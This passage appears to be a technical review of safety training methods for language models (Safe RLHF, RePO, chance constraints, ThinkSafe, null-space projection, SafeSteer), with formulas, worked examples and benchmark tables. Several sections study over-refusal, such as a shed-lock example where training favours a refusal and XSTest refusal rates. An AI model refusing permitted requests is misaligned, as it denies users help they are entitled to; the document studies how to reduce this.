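$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

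Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the weight on the cost changes. While the average cost is above the limit, $J_C$ is positive and the weight rises. Once the average is below the limit, the weight falls and helpfulness counts for more.

Over the three rounds, the share of Alpaca-7B's responses that people flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the model more helpful. Dai and colleagues compared their penalty weight, which changes during training, with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and the moderate ones (1 and 2) still did worse than the changing weight, with GPT-4 as the judge.

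### The averaging problem

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, use an example with two prompts to show how an average cost can hide a violation. Suppose the model's response to the first prompt has a cost of −10 and its response to the second has a cost of +5, for an average of −2.5.

| | First response | Second response | Average |
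|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | −10 | +5 | −2.5 |
| Cost with negative values set to zero | 0 | +5 | +2.5 |

The average cost is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though its second response is unsafe. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a penalty weight of 1, the Safe RLHF rule would lower the weight by about 2.5% at the next step. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation". If the developer sets negative costs to zero before averaging, the average becomes +2.5, and the penalty continues until the second response is safe.

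A stricter limit doesn't solve the problem. The example breaks the limit of −3 that Dai and colleagues used later, but the model could meet that limit by lowering the first response from −10 to −11 and leaving the unsafe one unchanged.

This also happens in real training. In one experiment, Peng and colleagues chose prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already under the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training against the average did not improve safety further. In their training logs, about a third of each 128-response batch was still unsafe near the end under Safe RLHF, compared with a few responses per batch under their own method.

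The same gap appears in simulated control tasks, although less often. In *BCPPO* (2026), 18 of 175 trained policies kept their mean cost within budget while the average cost of their worst episodes exceeded it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) notes more generally that a limit on expected cost doesn't determine how the cost is spread across episodes.

### The effect on responses that are already safe

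An ordinary multiplier gives every unit of cost the same weight. Lowering one response's cost from −10 to −11 therefore increases the model's reward as much as lowering another's from +5 to +4, although only the second change makes an unsafe response less harmful.

Suppose someone asks how to open a jammed lock on their own shed. A useful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of −2, and a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −12. Both are safe. With a price of 0.5, the ordinary objective gives

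$$3 - 0.5 \times (-2) = 4 \quad \text{for the answer}, \qquad 0 - 0.5 \times (-12) = 6 \quad \text{for the refusal}$$

so training favours the refusal, as it would at any price above 0.3. The rectified objective, $R - \lambda \max(C, 0)$, gives 3 and 0 because neither response violates the rule, and training favours the answer at any price.

The best theoretical argument for penalising only violations is that it removes a direct pressure towards over-refusal. The weight on an ordinary penalty does fall towards zero when the average is well under the limit, so this pressure on safe responses is strongest when the model has difficulty staying under the limit.

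The extra caution also helps by keeping safe responses some distance from the line between safe and unsafe. The rectified penalty stays at zero even if a response's score drifts from −10 to −0.1. If the cost model slightly misplaces the line, some of the responses near it will be unsafe.

### How RePO works

Peng and colleagues named their method Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO). It builds on PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. PPO doesn't use the raw cost of a response. A separate network, the critic, predicts the cost, and the update uses the difference between the actual cost and the prediction. This difference, the advantage, can be negative for an unsafe response that is merely less harmful than expected. Setting negative advantages to zero would therefore not single out violations, so RePO splits the batch by raw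 cost instead. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The model writes a response to each prompt in a batch $\mathcal{B}$, and the frozen reward and cost models score it.
2. The algorithm puts responses with $C \le 0$ in a safe group and the rest in an unsafe group.
3. Safe responses contribute only a helpfulness term, $L_r$. Unsafe responses contribute a mixture of helpfulness and cost:

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\left(L_r - \lambda L_c\right)$$

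4. The model updates on the sum of all these terms divided by the batch size.
5. The penalty rises by an amount that depends on the violations in the batch:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \min\left(\lambda_t + \frac{\alpha}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{B}} \max(C(x,y),0),\ \lambda_{max}\right)$$

6. The reward and cost critics update their predictions.

The fifth step can never lower $\lambda$. On Alpaca-7B, $\lambda$ started at 1, with a cap of 15 and $\alpha = 0.1$. The two-prompt example would raise it to 1.25 in one step, and to the cap in 56 steps if the model never improved. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps this growth from overwhelming the update. As $\lambda$ goes from 1 to 15, the weight on cost rises only from 0.50 to 0.94, while the weight on helpfulness falls from 0.50 to 0.06. The main effect of a growing $\lambda$ is therefore to stop helpfulness from counting in favour of unsafe responses.

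Peng and colleagues prove that the rectified problem is equivalent to the original one with a limit on every response. The proof lets $\lambda$ grow without bound, so that any violation makes the objective infinitely bad. This equivalence is not guaranteed for the capped version.

Using advantages also makes the penalty less strict than the objective suggests. If the critic predicts a cost of 6 and an unsafe response has a cost of 2, the cost term makes that response more likely. A safe refusal to the same prompt is scored only by the reward model and gains nothing for avoiding the penalty.

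RePO's safety penalty applies to a response only if it is unsafe, but the model also learns from other signals. Safe responses still train it to be helpful, a KL penalty keeps it close to the reference model, and an extra loss is applied to ordinary instruction data, which serves as a retain set. Good results from RePO therefore don't show that training on violations alone would work.

### Results against Safe RLHF and SACPO

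The second baseline, SACPO, comes from *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024). It also aims to meet an average limit, but it trains on preferences in separate stages for helpfulness and safety. In the table, "change in helpfulness" is the change in average reward from the starting model.

| Model and training | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
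|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, untrained | n/a | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, basic fine-tuning | n/a | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

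The Safe RLHF rows show the averaging problem. On Llama, the average cost was far below the limit of 0, yet the same cost model classified 23% of responses as unsafe. SACPO failed differently on Llama, with an average cost that stayed above 0, although it gained the most helpfulness on that model.

RePO had the highest safe rate on both models, whether the cost model or GPT-4o judged the responses. The two evaluations used mostly different prompts, which may explain part of the gap between their figures.

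Some of RePO's advantage over Safe RLHF could come from differences other than the rectified penalty, although Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of the penalty alone. For Alpaca, they used the publicly released Safe RLHF model from the first of its three rounds. For Llama, they trained both models themselves, but RePO's learning rate was 2.5 times as high as Safe RLHF's.

The evidence on helpfulness is weaker than the evidence on safety. The same reward model provided the training signal and measured helpfulness, so the model could have learned to produce what that particular reward model scores highly. In an independent comparison, GPT-4o preferred RePO's Alpaca model to the untrained one on 68% of prompts and preferred the untrained one on 8%. However, GPT-4o was instructed to give one overall score and prioritise harmlessness, so a safer but less useful response could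 win.

Peng and colleagues didn't benchmark knowledge, mathematics or coding. They also didn't test refusals on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, where a penalty that leaves safe responses alone should help most. Their results support RePO as a way to reduce violations, but don't show that it preserves capability or avoids over-refusal.

### A penalty that depends on the batch average

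Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also use a rectified penalty, but they average first and set negative values to zero afterwards:

$$\max_\theta\ J_R - \lambda \max(J_C, 0), \qquad J_C = \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] - d$$

Here $d$ is the limit itself, and $\lambda$ stays fixed during training. The penalty is zero while the average cost is within the limit, even if some responses are harmful. When the average exceeds the limit, the penalty applies to every response, including the safe ones. Training estimates the average from samples, so the method penalises only batches whose estimated average exceeds the limit. Pandit and colleagues say that their objective doesn't constrain each response separately, and argue that doing so would make the optimisation brittle.

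The averaging problem is milder here because their cost model gives scores between 0 and 1. A very safe response can't have a cost of −10, so it can offset only a little harm elsewhere. If the average cost is at most 0.1, for example, no more than 20% of responses can have a cost above 0.5. Safe RLHF could have the same protection if its cost model used a similar scale.

The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem that the best solution exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if $\lambda$ is at least $R_{max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward. With rewards of up to 10 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.05, $\lambda$ would have to be at least 200. Pandit and colleagues instead chose a moderate $\lambda$ by trying several values. No training run is sure to find the best solution either, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model they trained exceeds the limit by at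 most $\epsilon$.

Human judges compared that model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. With ties counted as half a win, it won 59% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness. Because Pandit and colleagues changed the cost model as well as the penalty, these results don't show which change helped.

### A limit on how many examples get worse

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, address a related problem, in which a developer fine-tunes an already aligned model on a new task and wants to keep its safety. They use a chance constraint, which limits how often something bad may happen rather than its average size. For each prompt in a fixed safety dataset, they measure how much less likely the approved safe response has become:

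$$\Delta_i = \log \pi_{ref}(\tilde{y}_i \mid \tilde{x}_i) - \log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}_i \mid \tilde{x}_i)$$

At most a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples may have $\Delta_i$ above a threshold $\tau$. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ is 5% and $\tau$ is 0.1.

Training can't follow the gradient of a count, because the count doesn't change until an example crosses the threshold. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace it with a ramp that is never below the count:

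$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(1 + \beta(\Delta_i - \tau),\, 0\big) \le \alpha$$

With their setting of $\beta = 10$, the 1 cancels against $\beta\tau$, and the condition becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(\Delta_i, 0) \le 0.005$$

This is RePO's rectified average, with cost replaced by the loss of safety relative to the reference model. The condition is also much stricter than one would expect from the 5% limit. If one example in 100 has $\Delta_i = 1$ and the rest are unchanged, only 1% of examples exceed the threshold, but the average is 0.01, so the condition fails.

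At each step, the algorithm leaves the ordinary fine-tuning update unchanged unless it would bring the model too close to the limit. In that case, the algorithm makes the smallest correction that keeps the model within the limit, so there is no penalty weight to tune. The limit applies to the dataset as a whole, although training estimates compliance from small batches. Only examples that have become worse contribute to the correction. Null-space projection, covered in the next section, also edits the update directly.

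A "failure" here means becoming worse than the reference model on a written answer, not producing a harmful response, so the method can't correct harmful behaviour the reference model already had. On Llama-3.1-8B, the aligned reference gave harmful responses to 78.6% of test prompts. After fine-tuning on sentiment classification with half the data harmful, the constrained model remained about as unsafe, with a rate of 77.6%, compared with 91.0% for ordinary fine-tuning.

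The cost in new learning depended on the task. On Qwen-3.5-4B, the results were:

| Training | Harmful responses, sentiment task | Sentiment accuracy | Harmful responses, mathematics task | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned reference | 35.0% | 94.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.6% | 97.3% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| Chance constraint | 34.0% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

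On sentiment, the constraint prevented the increase in harm but lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. On mathematics, it eliminated most of the improvement, though Entesari and Fazlyab point out that the methods with the lowest harm on that task learned even less. The main comparison doesn't include their algorithm with an average limit in place of the chance constraint, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the chance constraint.

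The four methods differ in when the safety penalty applies and which responses it affects:

| Method | When the penalty applies | What it affects | Where it is failure-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | At all times, at a varying price | Every response | Nowhere |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | When the average cost exceeds the limit | Every response | Per batch |
| RePO | When a response has a positive cost | That response | Per response |
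| Chance constraint | When an update threatens the limit on regressions | Safety examples that have become worse | Per dataset |

Other successors to Safe RLHF still limit cost but change how sure the developer can be that the model stays within the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model satisfies its limit. The high-confidence method adds a probabilistic guarantee, and another successor constrains the whole distribution of costs, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

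### Errors in the cost model

A failure-only penalty depends on the cost model giving each response a cost with the correct sign. In Safe RLHF, the sign was correct for 95.6% of test responses in the first round, but for only 84.5% and 85.9% in the next two. If a harmful response gets a negative cost, RePO treats it as safe and trains only on its helpfulness.

False alarms are a particular problem for a penalty that never decreases. Suppose a model is perfectly safe, but the cost model gives 5% of its responses a cost of +2. The rectified average is 0.1, so with RePO's Alpaca settings $\lambda$ rises by 0.01 at every step and reaches its cap after 1,400 steps. Training keeps pushing the model away from whatever triggers the false alarms.

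These triggers can be single words. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, someone writing a novel asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response suggests calling a locksmith or waiting. The Safe RLHF cost model scored that response as unsafe. The researchers also tested that cost model on Safe RLHF's responses to 1,000 prompts, and it marked only 94 as safe. Their own cost model marked 786 as safe, and human experts agreed with 714 of those.

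The figure of 94 is hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' results, in which a released Safe RLHF cost model marked 90.6% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe. The two groups used different prompts, but such a large gap may also mean that they interpreted the scores differently.

Pandit and colleagues blame the cost model's sensitivity to keywords on the ranking part of its training. Five responses to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, and Pandit and colleagues argue that the comparisons can therefore push a safe response's score above zero just because other responses are safer. But in the loss that Dai and colleagues published, every comparison also includes both responses' safety labels, so ten comparisons come with twenty label terms. The sensitivity may be real, but the imbalance is a doubtful explanation for it.

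A developer can also train against a range of possible scoring functions. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) optimises for the worst function within a set distance of the estimated one. This should help when the estimate is moderately wrong, but not if the range excludes the true function.

### Prices that oscillate

An adjustable penalty weight can make training oscillate. The weight rises while the model is unsafe, and it may keep rising until the model is too cautious. It then falls until unsafe responses return. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows this in a simple two-player problem, where one player controls each variable and one tries to maximise the product of the two variables while the other tries to minimise it. Each simultaneous update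 multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1 + a^2}$, where $a$ is the step size times the strength of the interaction. With $a = 0.1$, the distance grows by about 64% over 100 steps.

The average of all the models produced during training can still be close to the solution. This doesn't help a developer who deploys the last one, and averaging the weights of large models is rarely practical. Li, Ju and Shroff propose predicting the next values of the model and the penalty multiplier, then using the predictions to correct the update. They prove that the final model converges to the solution when training can choose response probabilities freely, and to a neighbourhood of the solution when a neural network has to represent them.

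RePO avoids the cycle by never lowering $\lambda$, and Certifiable Safe RLHF avoids it by keeping $\lambda$ fixed. Neither method can lower the penalty weight if it turns out to be too high. This matters less in RePO, where a large $\lambda$ has no effect on responses that the cost model scores as safe.

### When failures become rare

A safety signal that comes only from failures becomes rarer as training succeeds. If a model fails on one response in 1,000, a batch of 128 responses has about a 12% chance of containing a failure. Under RePO, the other 88% of batches have no safety signal, but every batch still rewards helpfulness. Responses can then become less safe until some fail and the penalty returns. Since $\lambda$ hasn't fallen, those failures receive the full penalty at once. Under Safe RLHF, safe responses keep supplying a signal, but $\lambda$ falls while the average is under the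 limit.

Fresh sampling will eventually catch a prompt on which the model has started failing again, but only if that prompt is in the training mix. In the conference version of *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) show how quickly such a mix loses its value:

| Prompts in the training mix | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompts not yet solved | 3,491 | 1,500 | 942 |
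| Safety prompts already solved | 379 | 1,449 | 2,471 |
| New attacks written by researchers | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Unrelated to safety | 1,448 | 1,480 | 1,501 |

They responded by writing new attacks against the latest model, and kept thousands of solved and unrelated prompts in the mix. The fall in harmful responses from 53.08% to 2.45% therefore came from training on a broad, changing set of prompts with a penalty that also applied to safe responses.

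## Limiting changes to the rest of the model

Training only on failures leaves out the solved and unrelated prompts that would hold the rest of the model's behaviour steady, so the developer needs another way to protect it. The main options, from easiest to hardest to set up, are a KL penalty, retain data, safety answers in the model's own words, projected updates and a loss that covers only selected tokens.

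### KL penalties

A KL penalty adds a second term to the safety loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{safety} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

It needs a set of prompts $D$ and computing time to run the reference model, but no written answers. The behaviour it protects depends on the prompts in $D$. Standard reinforcement learning uses the training prompts as $D$. This is a poor choice when those prompts are a set of failures, because the developer wants to change the reference model's behaviour on them.

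Suppose the reference model complies with one harmful request 90% of the time and with another 10% of the time, and training lowers both rates to 1%. If we count only whether the model complied or refused, the KL divergence is 2.2 for the first request and 0.07 for the second, so the KL penalty is about 30 times as large on the request that most needed correcting.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) saw this conflict when they trained two models for safety with GRPO in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*. The models became much safer without a KL penalty but lost a lot of general ability. Adding the penalty preserved their ability but made the safety training far less effective.

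The alternative is to apply the penalty to prompts whose answers should stay the same. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested this in *Selective Generalization*, but with the goals reversed. They taught models something new and tried to preserve alignment, whereas failure-only training teaches safety and tries to preserve everything else. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice, as a stand-in for behaviour that is acceptable only in a narrow setting. They had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to keep the model aligned on other subjects. Of the seven methods they tested, a KL penalty on those examples and DPO gave the best trade-offs, ahead of more complex methods that constrained the model's internal activations or projected its gradients.

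The simple method did less well in the other experiment. Gemma-2B learned to find greatest common divisors from examples in which the user's proposed answer was always right, and it began to agree with wrong answers too. The alignment data consisted of corrections to false claims about capital cities. A KL penalty helped, but gradient projection had the best result. The error bars over six training runs were wide.

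The main obstacle to carrying this over to failure-only training is that a few hundred prompts can't represent all of a model's general capability, which includes mathematics, coding, translation and much else. Coverage was a problem even for alignment. In the Gemma experiment, only corrections about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that topic. A KL penalty on chat prompts may therefore do little to preserve coding ability.

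### Retain data

Retain data needs good answers as well as prompts, and it lengthens training in proportion to its size. It also gives the model less information per example than a KL penalty does, because a retain example supplies only one correct next token at each position, while the penalty compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary.

In the medical experiment, mixing the 300 aligned examples into the training data slightly reduced general alignment. Giving them more weight improved alignment but weakened what the model was supposed to learn. A likely reason is that the model hadn't written those answers, so it learned the style of the dataset instead of holding on to its own behaviour. The reference model can write the retain answers instead, and then the two tools nearly coincide:

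$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{ref}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{ref}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big) + \text{constant}$$

Fine-tuning on the reference model's own answers is thus a sampled version of a KL penalty, with the two models in the opposite order.

Azarbal and colleagues also built a toy task that shows which behaviour is hardest to retain. They taught a model to assign colours to points by a rule, with a trigger word in each prompt, and then reversed the rule only for words about positive emotions. Accuracy on all other words should have stayed at 100%, but it fell to zero. Adding examples with one food word restored accuracy on that word and little else. Adding examples with five words from one category also improved accuracy on other categories. Accuracy recovered most slowly on words for negative emotions, which are closest in meaning to the positive-emotion words.

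Harmless prompts that resemble harmful requests are the ordinary prompts closest to the failures, so a retain set of general chat would probably protect them least. They should therefore make up a large share of the retain set.

### Safety answers in the model's own words

KL penalties and retain data counteract changes that the safety examples cause. A developer can also choose safety examples that cause smaller changes.

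The strongest evidence for this comes from *RL's Razor*, which compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Both methods used the same prompts and no KL penalty. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while scores on older benchmarks stayed almost level. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new skill only when scores on the older benchmarks fell.

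Reinforcement learning differs from fine-tuning in two ways that could explain this. It samples from the current model, and it makes bad answers less likely. A comparison of four algorithms on the science questions separated the effects of these two differences.

| | Learns only from good answers | Also pushes down bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the current model | Little forgetting | Little forgetting |
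| Uses fixed answers from elsewhere | More forgetting | More forgetting |

Sampling from the model during training reduced forgetting, but penalising bad answers made no clear difference. The negative signal alone is therefore not a reason to expect less forgetting from a method that penalises only failures.

The reason is easiest to see with a pass-or-fail check. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of the model's answers to a prompt pass a safety filter. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, show that for any distribution $r$ made up only of passing answers,

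$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,\pi_{ref}) = -\log \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,\pi_{ref}^{+})$$

where $\pi_{ref}^{+}$ is what remains of the model's own answers after filtering. The term $-\log \alpha$ is the unavoidable cost of becoming safe on that prompt. It is 0.7 if half of the answers already pass and 4.6 if only 1% do. The other term is the extra cost of using somebody else's safe answers, and it is zero if the model trains on its own.

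Under this equation, selecting failures doesn't guarantee a small change, because failures are prompts with a low $\alpha$, where even the smallest sufficient correction is large. The developer can only avoid making the change larger than necessary.

KL divergence is also an imperfect guide to forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image task but 71% in the language-model experiments. Other measures explained less in the toy task, with the size of the weight change explaining at most 58%. A small change to the weights is therefore weak evidence that a correction was harmless.

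In *Retaining by Doing*, fine-tuning a model on correct answers it wrote before training still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data substantially reduced the forgetting. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning usually made little difference, although it did matter for Llama models learning to follow instructions.

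Training a model on another model's answers doesn't always damage it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that demonstrations from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B than in Qwen3-14B. The fine-tuned Qwen3-14B even scored higher than the reinforcement-learning models on a set of graduate-level science questions.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces most of the damage to tokens where the model is confident in one word and the training answer contains another. Ignoring these tokens during training nearly eliminated forgetting. In safety training, however, ignoring them could remove the correction itself, because a model that always complies with a dangerous request is confident in the first words of its harmful answer.

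### ThinkSafe and distribution-grounded refinement

ThinkSafe gets safe answers even on prompts where the model normally fails. It adds an instruction to each harmful prompt, telling the model that the request is harmful and to refuse it. The model then writes its reasoning and a refusal. It answers harmless prompts as usual. A safety classifier removes unsafe responses, and the model trains on the rest without the added instruction.

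Lee and colleagues applied this to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. On Qwen3-4B, harmful responses on HarmBench fell from 38.2% to 9.6%, while average reasoning accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. Refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose only from 0.8% to 2.8%. On the 0.6B model, reasoning accuracy fell from 45.0% to 44.0%, compared with 39.9% for a method that used answers from the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

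A teacher's similarity in style mattered more than its similarity in size. When Qwen3-1.7B trained on safety data from a DeepSeek model of about the same size, its reasoning accuracy dropped by 22.6 points. But on Qwen3-8B, several methods with outside teachers preserved reasoning about as well as ThinkSafe did, though none made the model as safe.

ThinkSafe generates its data only once, so the answers become less on-policy as training proceeds. Adding a KL penalty on the harmless prompts helped with this. On the 0.6B model, it raised reasoning accuracy to 45.5% and made the model safer. The whole process took 3.5 hours, while reinforcement learning with GRPO took 21.3 hours and reached 45.7% accuracy.

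In one comparison run, Lee and colleagues sampled five ordinary answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time has a 3% chance of passing this test, so the remaining prompts were mostly ones it already handled well. Training Qwen3-8B on them did not improve safety. Its combined rate of harmful responses and over-refusals was 21.3%, compared with 19.6% before training and 4.5% with ThinkSafe. This supports the view that training on prompts the model already handles well achieves little, although ThinkSafe also used the added instruction, so prompt selection wasn't the only difference.

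A developer who already has a safety dataset can have the model rewrite it. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had s1.1-7B, a reasoning model, put each chain of thought and answer in its own words. When a rewrite exceeded a length limit or commented on the task, they used the original text instead. Before training, the model's average reasoning accuracy was 57.8%, and it gave safe responses 38.3% of the time.

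| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, rewritten | Safe responses, original wording | Safe responses, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting the data recovered much of the lost reasoning on two datasets and little on the third, and the model still lost between 9 and 16 points. The loss disappeared when Xie and colleagues trained a low-rank adapter (a small set of added weights) on the rewritten data instead of updating the whole model. The model then scored 59.2% on reasoning and 98.7% on safety. Training the adapter on the original wording left the model about as unsafe as before, so that run is not a useful comparison.

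A very small safety set can cause substantial over-refusal if every example in it ends in refusal. Xie and colleagues also trained a model on only ten harmful requests from R1-ACT with safe responses, which raised its share of safe responses to 88.4%. But the model then answered only 43.8% of harmless XSTest questions, down from 100%. When trained on the full dataset, which includes harmless requests, it answered 81.2%.

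### Projecting the update

Projection removes the part of an update that would alter the model's response to chosen inputs. Niu and colleagues apply it to reinforcement learning in null-space constrained policy optimization (NSPO).

Each layer of a model multiplies its inputs by matrices of weights. Take a tiny layer with weights $W$ and an ordinary input $k$:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Wk = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

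Suppose safety training proposes to add $\Delta$ to the weights. This would change the output for $k$ to $(3.4,\ 4.2)$. To prevent that, we multiply $\Delta$ by a projection matrix $P$, which removes everything that acts on $k$:

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = I - \frac{kk^T}{k^Tk} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & -0.2 \\ -0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

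Now $\Delta P k = 0$, so the layer treats $k$ as before but can still change its output for other inputs.

| Input | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,\ 1)$, the ordinary input we chose to protect | $(3,\ 4)$ | $(3,\ 4)$ |
| $(1,\ 0)$, from a harmful prompt | $(1,\ 3)$ | $(1.2,\ 2.9)$ |
| $(1,\ 0.5)$, an ordinary input we left out | $(2,\ 3.5)$ | $(2.1,\ 3.45)$ |

The projection protects the chosen inputs and any weighted sum of them, but as the last row shows, it gives no guarantee for other inputs, even ordinary ones. If we added $(1,\ 0.5)$ to the protected set, every input to this small layer would be a weighted sum of the two protected inputs, so $P$ would be zero and the layer couldn't learn anything.

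Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so more room remains, but the trade-off is the same. Niu and colleagues computed their projections from 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematics and coding tasks. As they increased the sample from 500 to 2,000, general ability improved and safety got worse. A mixed sample preserved ability better than a sample from any one domain. Activations from real text have a small component in nearly every direction, so NSPO allows changes in directions that the sample barely uses. The protection is therefore only approximate, even for the sampled inputs.

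Projection takes more work to set up than a KL penalty, but it can run faster. On Llama-3-8B, a training step took 85 seconds with projection and 108 seconds with the KL penalty.

In the NSPO paper's tests on Qwen2.5-7B, NSPO cut attack success on HarmBench from 13.8% to 0.5% and left accuracy on school mathematics at 82%. None of the paper's 14 benchmarks was designed to detect over-refusal. In the SafeSteer paper's comparison, NSPO did not reduce HarmBench attack success on the same model, which stayed at 5.0%. The two papers used different judges and evaluation settings, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

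*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different projection, which computes the gradient of the loss on each of several small sets of general data and removes those directions from each safety update. For a very small step, this keeps the average loss on each set constant. Real steps are larger, so the method recomputes the directions periodically. The average can also stay constant while the model gets worse on some examples and better on others. Adding projection to fine-tuning followed by DPO raised the average gain across tests of safety, truthfulness, helpfulness and robustness from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen2.5-7B.

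### Restricting the loss to selected tokens

Li and colleagues train a model with SafeSteer in three stages.

1. **Build a teacher that refuses.** They run the model on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions and compute a direction in its internal activations that separates them. A copy of the model with this direction added refuses between 95% and 100% of harmless requests.
2. **Choose the tokens.** The teacher writes eight short refusals to each of the 160 harmless instructions. At each position, the 200 tokens whose probability rose most compared with the original model get one vote each. The 50 tokens with the most votes form the set $S$. Looking only at the first position selects words such as "Sorry". Looking at the first five or seven adds words such as "illegal" and "harmful".
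3. **Train on harmful prompts.** The model writes eight responses to each of 100 harmful prompts. At every position, the loss compares its probabilities $p_s$ with the teacher's probabilities $p_t$, but only for tokens in $S$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{v \in S} p_s(v)\,\log \frac{p_s(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

Because this sum covers only part of the vocabulary, it isn't a true KL divergence. Each term is smallest when the model's probability is $1/e$, or about 37%, of the teacher's. The loss therefore pulls the model towards refusing without making it copy the teacher completely. When Li and colleagues rescaled the probabilities to make the sum a true KL divergence, Qwen2.5-7B became even safer, but its average capability fell by 3 points.

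They compared SafeSteer with five other methods on four models. DPO-Mix trains on equal amounts of helpfulness and safety preference data. MoCAN maximises reward under a safety constraint, and BFPO combines safety and helpfulness in one preference loss. Each table cell gives the average attack success rate on seven safety benchmarks, then the average score on five capability benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B |
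|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.87% / 71.7 | 4.59% / 68.9 | 5.26% / 63.6 | 3.75% / 63.6 |
| DPO-Mix | 1.70% / 67.1 | 8.89% / 61.4 | 4.42% / 61.6 | 15.76% / 61.2 |
| MoCAN | 1.13% / 69.4 | 4.92% / 68.4 | 2.74% / 57.8 | 3.64% / 62.7 |
| W-DOOR | 2.78% / 48.0 | 8.93% / 54.2 | 3.50% / 34.0 | 3.67% / 37.8 |
| BFPO | 1.14% / 71.5 | 3.75% / 69.5 | 5.34% / 63.1 | 2.49% / 63.0 |
| NSPO | 1.18% / 71.4 | 4.68% / 68.9 | 5.35% / 63.2 | 3.75% / 63.1 |
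| SafeSteer | 0.91% / 71.4 | 1.48% / 69.2 | 4.06% / 62.9 | 3.54% / 63.2 |

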